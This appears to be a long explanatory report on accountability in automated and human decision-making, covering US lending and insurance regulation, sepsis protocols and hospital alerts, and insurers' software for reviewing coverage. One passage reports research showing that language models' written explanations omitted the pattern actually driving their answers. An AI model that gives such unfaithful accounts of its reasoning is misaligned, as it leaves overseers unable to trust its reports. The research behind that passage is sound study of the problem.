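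How people use automation also depends on what they are held accountable for. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance caught more of the problems the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. So holding people accountable for being right can reduce automation bias, at least among students in a laboratory.

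### What regulators ask for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, gives this duty as an example of transparency about single decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, and "you failed to reach the qualifying score" isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the lender must give factors that the loan officer actually reviewed or, if it used a scorecard, factors that the scorecard actually scored.

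The commentary also describes how to extract reasons from a scorecard, by picking out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark. A loan officer with a bad feeling about an applicant has no such procedure for identifying the reasons behind it.

In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models with a less demanding version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to force changes, and covers documentation in two sentences. Regulators will not criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew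 guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that wants less work on model risk therefore has some reason to prefer a fixed rule. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing fast. State supervisors have partly filled this gap. According to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026), their national organisation published an examination framework in September with specific questions about generative AI.

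Insurance regulators ask for more. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, in December 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reports that 24 states, counting the District of Columbia, had issued it by August 2025. Under the bulletin, every insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems that covers internal audit, record retention and checks on whether the insurer can reproduce and trace what its models do. Most of this concerns the insurer's controls, with very little on individual claims, much as Power would have predicted.

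One draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a newer questionnaire for examiners, asks for the name and version of each high-risk model and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced a system. The NAIC planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption in November 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that examiners would also ask whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse decisions, and whether overrides happen and are recorded. It suggests override rates as one measure of whether review works. A rate near zero warrants questions, but it could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are afraid to overrule it. Once examiners watch the rate, an insurer can also raise it with a few harmless overrides.

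Like the bank guidance, version 7.0 lets examiners leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas. But an insurer that relied on its employees' unaided judgement would need no AI programme, only ordinary claim files. These duties therefore make fixed rules more attractive than complex models, though they do not necessarily make automation more attractive than people.

The EU's AI Act has more specific logging duties. High-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, must record events automatically. The companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is a short time for a loan that may default years later. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. These include the times of use, the input that led to a match and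 the people who verified it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Replaying the decision

Supporters of automation can fairly claim that a fixed rule is easier to audit than a person. Anyone with the Kentucky form and the points table can recalculate the risk level and find any mistake the officer made. Bushway, Owens and Piehl could study arithmetic errors in sentencing recommendations because they could redo the sums. A judge cannot decide the same case again as if she had never seen it. But reapplying a rule repeats any flaw in it, so it cannot show that 7 points was the right weight for a pending case.

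The claim that a recorded rule is easier to defend than a judgement gets weaker as systems become more complex. Experts can read the rules of an older, hand-written system, as *Shaping Our Tools* points out, but many newer models derive their rules from data, and nobody can easily inspect those rules. Some also change over time, so the same person may get a different answer next month. To reproduce an old decision, an auditor needs the exact inputs, the model as it was that day and the software that prepared the data.

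The vendor may hold most of this information. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods. In the NAIC surveys that Cole and colleagues summarise, about 16% of homeowners insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limited disclosure to regulators. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) describes a presentation in which regulators were told to consider whether an insurer can reconstruct a system's outputs, and how fast vendor updates can change the system's behaviour.

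Language model outputs are also hard to reproduce, because the models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same question 1,000 times to a model with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which changed tiny rounding errors and occasionally the next word. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size didn't matter, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Exact replay is therefore possible if the vendor preserves the model and accepts the slower speed.

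Reading a stored explanation of a decision is no substitute for rerunning the decision. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also invent reasons for their decisions, so an auditor should be about as wary of a fluent explanation from a person as of one from a model.

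The signature is even weaker evidence. Cole and colleagues mention a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna over a report that it used an algorithm to reject claims without a physician's review. Timestamps can sometimes disprove a review, for example if a doctor opened and signed 60 files in ten minutes, but they can't confirm one, because a file can stay open for ten minutes without being read. Even if the doctor did read the file, the log wouldn't contain a target like the one at naviHealth. An outsider could find that only in internal documents like those the families suing UnitedHealth want to see.

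## Standard protocols and clinical decision support in hospitals

Auditors like protocols because an outsider can check them. Hospitals had another reason to standardise care, because researchers had found large differences in how doctors treated similar patients that nobody could justify.

### Tonsils in Vermont

In the late 1960s John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, was planning health services for Vermont and expected to find towns with too little care. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, recount that he and Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 areas, according to which hospital people used most, and compared surgery, admissions and spending per person. The rates varied widely between areas whose residents were much alike. Dartmouth Medicine's *Braveheart*, a profile of Wennberg, reports that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils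 by the age of 15, compared with 20% in neighbouring Waterbury.

Doctors said such gaps were inevitable because nobody knew the right rate of surgery. Wennberg thought this was a reason to find out, since unnecessary operations cost money and occasionally kill patients. He also found more surgery where there were more surgeons. In a later comparison, Boston's doctors used twice as many resources on their patients as New Haven's did, but death rates in the two cities were almost the same.

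Some variation in care is reasonable. In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams studied how Medicare patients' use of care changed when they moved to another region. They attribute 40% to 50% of regional variation to the patients, including their health and preferences, and the rest to the place. Wennberg's work in Maine found two defensible views of prostate surgery. Some doctors operated early to prevent later problems, while others operated only to relieve symptoms. A protocol based on one view would make Maine's surgeons consistent, but it would be wrong for patients who preferred the other.

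### An insurer tests its underwriters

Wennberg compared different patients, so a sceptic could argue that people in Stowe had worse tonsils. A noise audit rules out that explanation by giving the same case to many professionals. The best-known one comes from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, 48 underwriters at a large insurer took part in 2015.

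Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) explain the method in *Noise*, an article that came out before the book of the same title. They used two unnamed financial firms, probably the ones in the book. Managers wrote realistic case files, and staff spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. All staff did this on the same day so that word couldn't spread, and nobody told them that the study was about agreement. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their answers by the average of the two. If one employee answered $600 and the other $1,000, the relative difference would be 50%.

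Executives had expected disagreement of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. People with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) gives the book's median figures as 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. The managers had never noticed because two underwriters rarely price the same policy, and each assumes that a competent colleague would agree with her.

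The audits covered only ten cases, but the disagreement was so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

### Consistent and wrong

A noise audit doesn't need to know the right answer. This makes it cheap, but it also means that the audit can't detect an error that everybody shares. Statisticians call the average error bias, and the two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

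Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right premium is $10,000 and the underwriters' quotes average that amount, with a standard deviation of $5,000, which is roughly what a typical gap of 55% implies if their answers follow a bell curve. An underwriter picked at random then has an average squared error of 25 million. A formula that always quotes $14,000 has a squared error of 16 million, so it does better even though it overcharges every customer by 40%. A formula that always quotes $16,000 has a squared error of 36 million, so it does worse than the underwriters despite being perfectly consistent.

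With that much noise, even a poor rule can beat an individual expert, though it may still lose to the average of several. Averaging nine independent quotes cuts the squared error in this example to about 2.8 million, but few employers will pay nine people to price one policy. Averaging also removes only noise, not bias, as Kahneman points out in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*.

Errors are also harder to find when everyone makes the same ones. Wennberg noticed the tonsillectomy rates because Stowe's differed from Waterbury's. If every town in Vermont had removed the tonsils of 70% of its children, he would have had no difference to investigate.

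### Sepsis, from one emergency department to a federal rule

In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial of 263 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at one hospital in Detroit. Half received a six-hour protocol called early goal-directed therapy. Doctors threaded a catheter into a large vein near the heart, measured pressure and oxygen there, and gave fluids, drugs or blood until the readings reached set targets. In the protocol group, 30.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 46.5% under usual care. International guidelines soon recommended the approach.

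Three much larger trials then tested it against what doctors were doing anyway.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (2014) | 31 US emergency departments | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE (2014) | 51 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe (2015) | 56 English hospitals | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

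ProCESS counted deaths in hospital within 60 days, and the other two trials counted all deaths within 90. None found a significant difference. ProCESS also tested a simpler protocol without the mandatory catheter, and 18.2% of those patients died, again no clear improvement.

The trials show that experienced teams treating sepsis early gained nothing from the detailed targets. Most patients in every group had already received antibiotics and a good deal of fluid before the researchers assigned them to a treatment, so the results are not evidence that hospitals can safely delay care. By 2014 "usual care" included much of what had been new in Detroit, possibly because of the guidelines.

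New York State provides better evidence for compulsory protocols. After a 12-year-old boy, Rory Staunton, died of sepsis that doctors had missed, the state required every hospital from 2013 to adopt a sepsis protocol, train its staff and report its results. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared New York with four other states, using about a million admissions to 509 hospitals. Deaths among patients with sepsis fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% elsewhere. After adjustment, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the other states (confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). This is a large benefit and the comparison is fair, although New York started with the highest death rate and so may have had the most room to improve.

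Christopher Seymour and colleagues analyzed the New York data on 49,331 patients. The odds of death rose by about 4% for each hour that antibiotics were delayed, but they found no clear effect of finishing the fluids sooner. The study was observational, but it suggests that the antibiotics helped patients more than the part of the protocol that Hart refused to carry out.

### How a suggestion becomes an order

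CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, introduced a sepsis measure called SEP-1 in October 2015. The measure requires staff to take blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and measure lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within three hours of recognising severe sepsis. Patients with very low blood pressure or high lactate should also receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. Further steps follow within six hours.

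A case fails SEP-1 if staff miss even one required step. If each case requires seven steps and a hospital completes each step 95% of the time, only about 70% of its cases will pass.

The SEP-1 measure requires a 30 ml/kg dose that the main guideline only weakly recommends. The guideline's 2021 edition, from the international Surviving Sepsis Campaign, downgraded the dose from a strong recommendation to a weak one, worded "we suggest", that rests on low-quality evidence. SEP-1 can't represent a weak recommendation, because a chart either passes or fails. Hospitals then turn the suggestion into an instruction for nurses and other staff. They build the dose into an order set, a list of prefilled orders that a doctor can sign with one click, and an alert prompts staff to open it. A quality department reads a sample of charts and reports the failures to managers, often on a dashboard.

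Later versions of SEP-1 allow a smaller dose if a doctor or another clinician with prescribing rights records the amount and the reason, such as kidney failure. With that note, a chart like that of Hart's patient could pass. But a staff nurse can't write the exception, so a nurse who notices the catheter needs a prescriber to agree.

Only a small part of a hospital's Medicare payment depends on SEP-1. The measure counts towards Medicare's value-based purchasing programme, which takes 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes it according to their scores. HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, summarises the latest payment rules in *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), which puts the pool at about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals, or an average of $776,000 each. When CMS added SEP-1, it was one of six safety measures that together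 made up a quarter of the score. At that weighting, about $32,000 a year depends on SEP-1 for an average hospital.

A hospital that doesn't report its quality data at all loses far more. According to HFMA, such a hospital gets an annual payment increase of 1.5% instead of 2.3%, which would cost the same average hospital around $310,000. Medicare will also start penalising hospitals for sepsis readmissions in the 2030 financial year. But a nurse's decision about one bag of fluid has no noticeable effect on any of these sums. If staff feel strong pressure over single cases, most of it must come from managers who watch the compliance rate and from the fear of being the person who ignored a septic patient.

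### Has SEP-1 saved lives?

In the most favourable large study, Sean Townsend and colleagues (2022) matched Medicare patients whose care complied with SEP-1 to similar patients whose care did not. Among patients whose care complied, 21.8% died within 30 days, compared with 27.5% of the others.

A gap like this can appear even if compliance has no effect on survival. Imagine 500 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 500 with a confusing illness, of whom 30% die, whether or not staff follow the protocol. Staff follow it for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Then 16.7% of the patients who got compliant care die, compared with 25% of the rest. Townsend's matching should remove some of this gap, but only the part due to differences recorded in the data.

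Researchers have since tested that explanation. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports a 2025 study in which patients whose care did not comply with the bundle were older and had more other illnesses and more complicated symptoms. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality.

*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies. Twelve looked at whether patients did better when their own care complied with SEP-1. Five of those found a benefit in at least one group of patients, but only one found a significant reduction in deaths overall, according to OR Manager (2025). The other five studies looked at whether deaths fell after SEP-1 began. One found a benefit, but it didn't account for the possibility that deaths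 were already falling, according to MIMS's *Does SEP-1 increase sepsis mortality?* None of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias.

The evidence for SEP-1 is weak, while the evidence for New York's mandate is fairly good, although both call for similar treatment. New York let each hospital write its own protocol, which may have made it easier to leave out patients who didn't fit. It also acted first, when there was more room for improvement. Neither explanation has much direct support. SEP-1 may still help patients, since poor studies can miss a real benefit, and even a modest benefit would matter because sepsis is so common.

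The Infectious Diseases Society of America asked for changes in 2020 because it worried that SEP-1 led to overdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics. Ford also objects to the rigid scoring. The review warns that an all-or-nothing mandate "may disempower clinicians from providing personalized care" (quoted in REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*), but the 17 studies didn't measure whether this happens.

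### Alerts that doctors ignore

A typical alert system recalculates a score whenever new data arrive, or every few minutes, and sends a warning when the score passes a threshold. Some warnings only appear in a column of the patient list, while others interrupt the user, who has to respond before doing anything else. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an interrupting alert went to the nurse, and staff then called a "sepsis huddle" to decide together what to do.

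Doctors often override automated drug alerts. In a 2014 paper, Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient clinics and found that doctors had overridden 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but this varied greatly with the type of alert. For allergy warnings, 92% of overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Doctors also overrode 78% of warnings about a patient's kidneys, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate.

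In a 2018 study of intensive care units, Adrian Wong and colleagues found that 82% of overrides of medication alerts were appropriate, but patients suffered harm from a drug about six times as often after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

Making alerts harder to override can also do harm. Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed. Combining the drugs is risky in general, but for those patients going without the drug was more dangerous.

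A doctor can usually dismiss a drug alert with one click, and nobody counts how often she does. After a sepsis alert, a quality department will later check how quickly she responded. Doctors' different responses to the two kinds of alert fit the idea of a deviation penalty, but drug alerts are also more numerous and more often trivial, which alone might explain why doctors ignore them.

### Epic's sepsis model

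The dispute over Epic's model began in earnest with Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model's scores to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, using a threshold within Epic's recommended range. For every 1,000 stays, the results come to:

| | Patient had sepsis | No sepsis |
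|---|---|---|
| Model would have alerted | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged didn't have it. When one patient had sepsis and another didn't, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which are too imprecise about when the illness began.

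A warning is only useful if it comes before the doctor has worked out the answer. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, restricted the test to scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model then ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A blood-culture order is a sign that a doctor already suspects infection. The model does much better once such signs are in the record, so its warnings partly reflected doctors' own suspicions.

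Yet the same model has helped patients in practice. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department, and doctors and pharmacists saw Epic's sepsis warnings for about half of them. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Even a mediocre predictor can speed up treatment if it prompts busy staff to recheck the right patients.

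Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which Epic's sepsis prediction model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These hospitals particularly need a good alert. In 2022 Epic released an overhauled version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it, which should help.

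The best trial of sepsis alerts so far used a much simpler rule than Epic's, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced the electronic alert ward by ward, in random order, at five Saudi hospitals and published the results in *JAMA* in 2025. Among some 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower when the alert was on. Healio's *Analysis shows alert systems are valuable tools to reduce sepsis-related death* (2024) reports a pooled analysis of emergency department studies that also found fewer deaths, though many of the studies were before-and-after comparisons.

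The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a newer product, is the first AI sepsis tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. Bhargava tested it at five institutions, only on patients whose doctor had already ordered a blood culture. It therefore explicitly relies on the doctor's suspicion of infection and helps her judge how ill the patient is.

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that every sepsis-prediction programme it reviewed also gave staff training, new procedures and extra attention along with the software, so a fall in deaths doesn't show that the prediction caused it.

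### Nurses who say they can't refuse

In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Melissa Beebe, a UC Davis nurse, had received an alert that a leukaemia patient might have sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because leukaemia can cause the same abnormal white-cell count. Hospital rules required her to draw blood for tests anyway, and she did. She could have overridden the alert with a doctor's approval, but she would have risked discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

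The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a large American union, in which 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were bad for patients. Within that group, 17% could override the algorithm themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. So about one in six of all the nurses surveyed had been prompted in this way and could not override the algorithm on their own. In a 2024 survey by the same union, half the nurses worked for employers that used software to rate how much care patients needed, and 69% of those nurses said the ratings didn't match their own.

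This evidence shows that some hospitals have such rules and that Hart's experience wasn't unique, but it can't show how common the rules are. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the survey didn't check whether the nurse or the algorithm was right. The doctors who wrongly dismissed kidney warnings show that clinicians can be confident and mistaken. Nurses also need a doctor's permission for much of their work, with or without software. In Beebe's case, obeying meant doing a blood test, which for most patients is a small burden compared with the risk of missing sepsis, though it is a larger one for a patient with leukaemia.

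### Medicare tries to make doctors ask the computer

Congress went further with medical scans in a 2014 law, which required doctors to consult approved software before ordering CT, MRI and similar scans for Medicare patients. The software compared each order with the law's "appropriate use criteria", which the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (2023) describes as evidence-based guidelines for choosing a scan. Doctors could ignore the advice, but under the law, those who departed from the criteria most often would eventually have needed prior authorisation for their scans.

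The radiology department had to include proof of the consultation on its claim, or Medicare would not pay for the scan. A radiologist could therefore lose her fee because a family doctor at another practice had skipped the consultation.

Medicare had already tested the software in an imaging demonstration that ended in 2013, and it had contributed little. Peter Hussey and colleagues analysed 117,348 orders from the demonstration and found that the software had no relevant guideline for about two-thirds of them. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from 74% to 81% after doctors began to see its advice. Some of that rise may have come from doctors learning which reason to enter, since the rating depended on what they typed.

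CMS repeatedly postponed the penalties and never imposed them. It paused the programme and withdrew the regulations from January 2024 (CMS, *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*). The agency blamed the difficulty of running the claims-based reporting, according to APS Medical Billing's *2024 Update* (2024). The Texas Medical Association, a long-standing opponent, calls the steps burdensome, costly and duplicative in *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program*.

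The programme failed because of billing problems, and nobody found out whether the penalties would have improved doctors' choices. Some hospitals still use the software. The American College of Radiology (2024) reports that CMS encouraged hospitals already using it to continue, and that some facilities used it in negotiations with private insurers.

### The same treatment everywhere

Some protocols have clearly saved lives. In a 2000 trial of 861 patients with severe lung injury, 31% died under a protocol that set ventilators to give smaller breaths, compared with 40% under ordinary settings. A few years later, Peter Pronovost and colleagues got 103 intensive care units in Michigan to follow five simple steps for using catheters in large veins, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Bloodstream infections fell by about two-thirds over 18 months. Nurses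 could stop a doctor who skipped a step, so the protocol gave them more power to object, the opposite of what Hart experienced.

Some standard measures, such as hand-washing, suit nearly every patient, but others, such as giving two litres of fluid, do not. In Zambia, Ben Andrews and colleagues tested a protocol for treating sepsis early on 212 adults with low blood pressure, most of whom had HIV. It called for generous fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure and blood transfusions. A similar approach had looked excellent in Detroit, but in Zambia 48% of the protocol group died, against 33% under usual care. The Zambian hospital had few ventilators for patients whose lungs filled with fluid.

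A measure can also change which patients get the treatment. Medicare once scored hospitals on whether patients with pneumonia received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Manreet Kanwar and colleagues compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after this target was introduced. The share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%, which suggests that doctors were treating patients before establishing the diagnosis. Medicare relaxed the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

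Software can spread an error faster than a guideline can. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% at 24 American hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Covid can produce many of the same signs as bacterial sepsis, and the model had been trained on patients who never had Covid. Every hospital running it got the extra alerts at the same time, when its staff were least able to check them.

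Tight control of blood sugar may be the hospital protocol that did the most harm. A 2001 trial at one Belgian hospital found that keeping blood sugar very low with insulin cut deaths in surgical intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%, and hospitals in many countries made this their protocol. In 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial compared tight control with a looser target in 6,104 patients. More patients died under tight control, 27.5% against 24.9%, or 26 extra deaths per thousand. The trial was possible because its hospitals were still willing to use the looser target for half their patients. Once a payer scores hospitals on following a protocol, every patient in the comparison group counts as a failure, which makes such a trial much harder to run.

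## Health insurers: how coverage review is automated and what is left to the reviewer

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, replace the government's own Medicare coverage for about 33 million people. Almost all of them need the insurer's permission, called prior authorisation, for at least some care, usually the expensive kind. Insurers received nearly 53 million requests for it in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF. That is about 145,000 requests a day, which gives insurers an obvious reason to let software handle as many as it can.

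### One request, from the form to the appeal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI of a patient's knee. Someone at the practice fills in a form with the diagnosis, a code for the scan and a summary of the notes. Insurers can't look in the medical record directly, and the person who writes the summary often has no clinical training, as Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out. The insurer may therefore never see a detail that would have justified the scan.

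The insurer's software then compares the form with the plan's criteria, which might require six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan. If the form meets all the criteria, the software can approve the request without human involvement. Otherwise the request goes to a nurse or another clinician, who at many companies can approve it but not deny it. If the clinician can't approve it, it goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. The medical director can approve it, deny it or approve part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

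After a denial, the patient or her doctor can appeal to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer stands by its decision, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

| Step | Who gains from automating or tightening it |
|---|---|
| Intake | Vendors, who sell form-filling tools to practices and form-reading tools to insurers |
| Matching to criteria | The insurer, which needs fewer reviewers and gets the same answer for the same form |
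| Automatic approval | The patient and her doctor, who get a quick answer |
| Routing to a clinician | The insurer, which can concentrate its staff on costly or doubtful requests |
| Denial | The insurer, which doesn't pay for the treatment, and any vendor that earns a share of the savings; also the patient, if the treatment would have done her no good |
| Appeal | The patient if she wins, and the insurer whenever nobody appeals |

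### How software that only approves can cause denials

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Even if these statements are true, the software could still have a large effect on who gets a denial.

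In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the coverage rules and 100 don't. The software can only approve a request or pass it to a doctor. Of the requests they review, the doctors refuse 90% of those that don't meet the rules and mistakenly refuse 10% of those that do. The insurer can choose how readily the software approves requests.

| | Generous setting | Strict setting |
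|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 820 | 510 |
| Doctors review | 180 | 490 |
| Doctors wrongly deny | 10 | 40 |
| Doctors rightly deny | 72 | 81 |

The strict setting quadruples the wrongful denials, even though a doctor signs each one and no doctor has changed her standards. It also stops nine more requests that break the rules, which is a legitimate reason for an insurer to want it. If the insurer doesn't hire more doctors, each doctor has nearly three times as many files to read, so the 10% error rate will probably rise.

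Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway." She isn't neutral, because her clients lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but the arithmetic supports her claim. She adds that doctors and hospitals don't know what the software looks for. They can spend time adding detail to every form without knowing whether it helps, or send the usual paperwork and risk a delay.

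### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, software picked out claims to refuse and doctors signed the refusals. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described the system, called PxDx, for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to medical directors, who could sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the directors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours, or less than a third of one doctor's working time over the same period.

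Patients who sued Cigna allege that its doctors rejected claims without reviewing them. Cigna replies that its PxDx system is simple sorting technology, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, cheap procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit go ahead, but no court has decided whether the reviews were adequate.

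Cigna's point about timing is fair, but the patient may still have to pay. Nick van Terheyden, a patient in the 2023 report, got a bill of about $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and he had to go to an outside reviewer to get the denial reversed. A longer review would probably have changed nothing for many mismatched codes, but finding the exceptions requires opening the medical record, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

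### What nH Predict estimates

NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, makes forecasts about patients who leave hospital for a nursing home. According to a court filing by UnitedHealth Group in February 2026, it estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital. According to a press account quoted in *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026), staff enter facts such as age, living situation and physical abilities, and the tool compares the patient with a database of 6 million others.

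About 1,500 care coordinators at naviHealth, mostly nurses and therapists, review patients who are already in a facility. They can extend coverage but can't end it. If a coordinator isn't sure that a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors.

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used nH Predict's forecasts in place of its doctors' decisions. STAT's reporting about the 1% target supports part of this allegation. STAT also reported that the target had been 3% the year before. If that is right, the change cut coordinators' already limited room to depart from the forecasts by two-thirds.

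UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they don't rely on nH Predict.

Even by UnitedHealth's own account, nH Predict has some influence, because coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The company says the schedule depends on the coordinator's clinical judgement. Suppose the tool predicts a stay of 16 days for one patient and 30 for another. The coordinator might then schedule the first patient's review for day 14 and the second's for day 28. If both are recovering equally slowly, the first patient faces a possible denial two weeks earlier and may face several more reviews before she is ready to go home. Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, so some reviews would happen without the tool.

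The best evidence in favour of nH Predict is a peer-reviewed study, summarised by Dinerstein, which found that the tool reduced post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) by 13%. Most of the reduction came from nursing-home stays of more than 30 days, which fell by 56%. The reduction was larger at for-profit homes, which have more reason to keep patients longer than necessary. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not rise, which is good evidence that many of the days cut weren't keeping anyone alive or out of hospital. The study doesn't show whether patients walked as well afterwards or how much work fell on their families.

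### The Senate's denial rates

In October 2024 the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on documents obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. According to the report, UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The staff observed that the rate rose while the company was introducing automated processes (Axios, 2024). Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was 16 times its overall rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The ratio is high partly because Humana denied few requests of other kinds.

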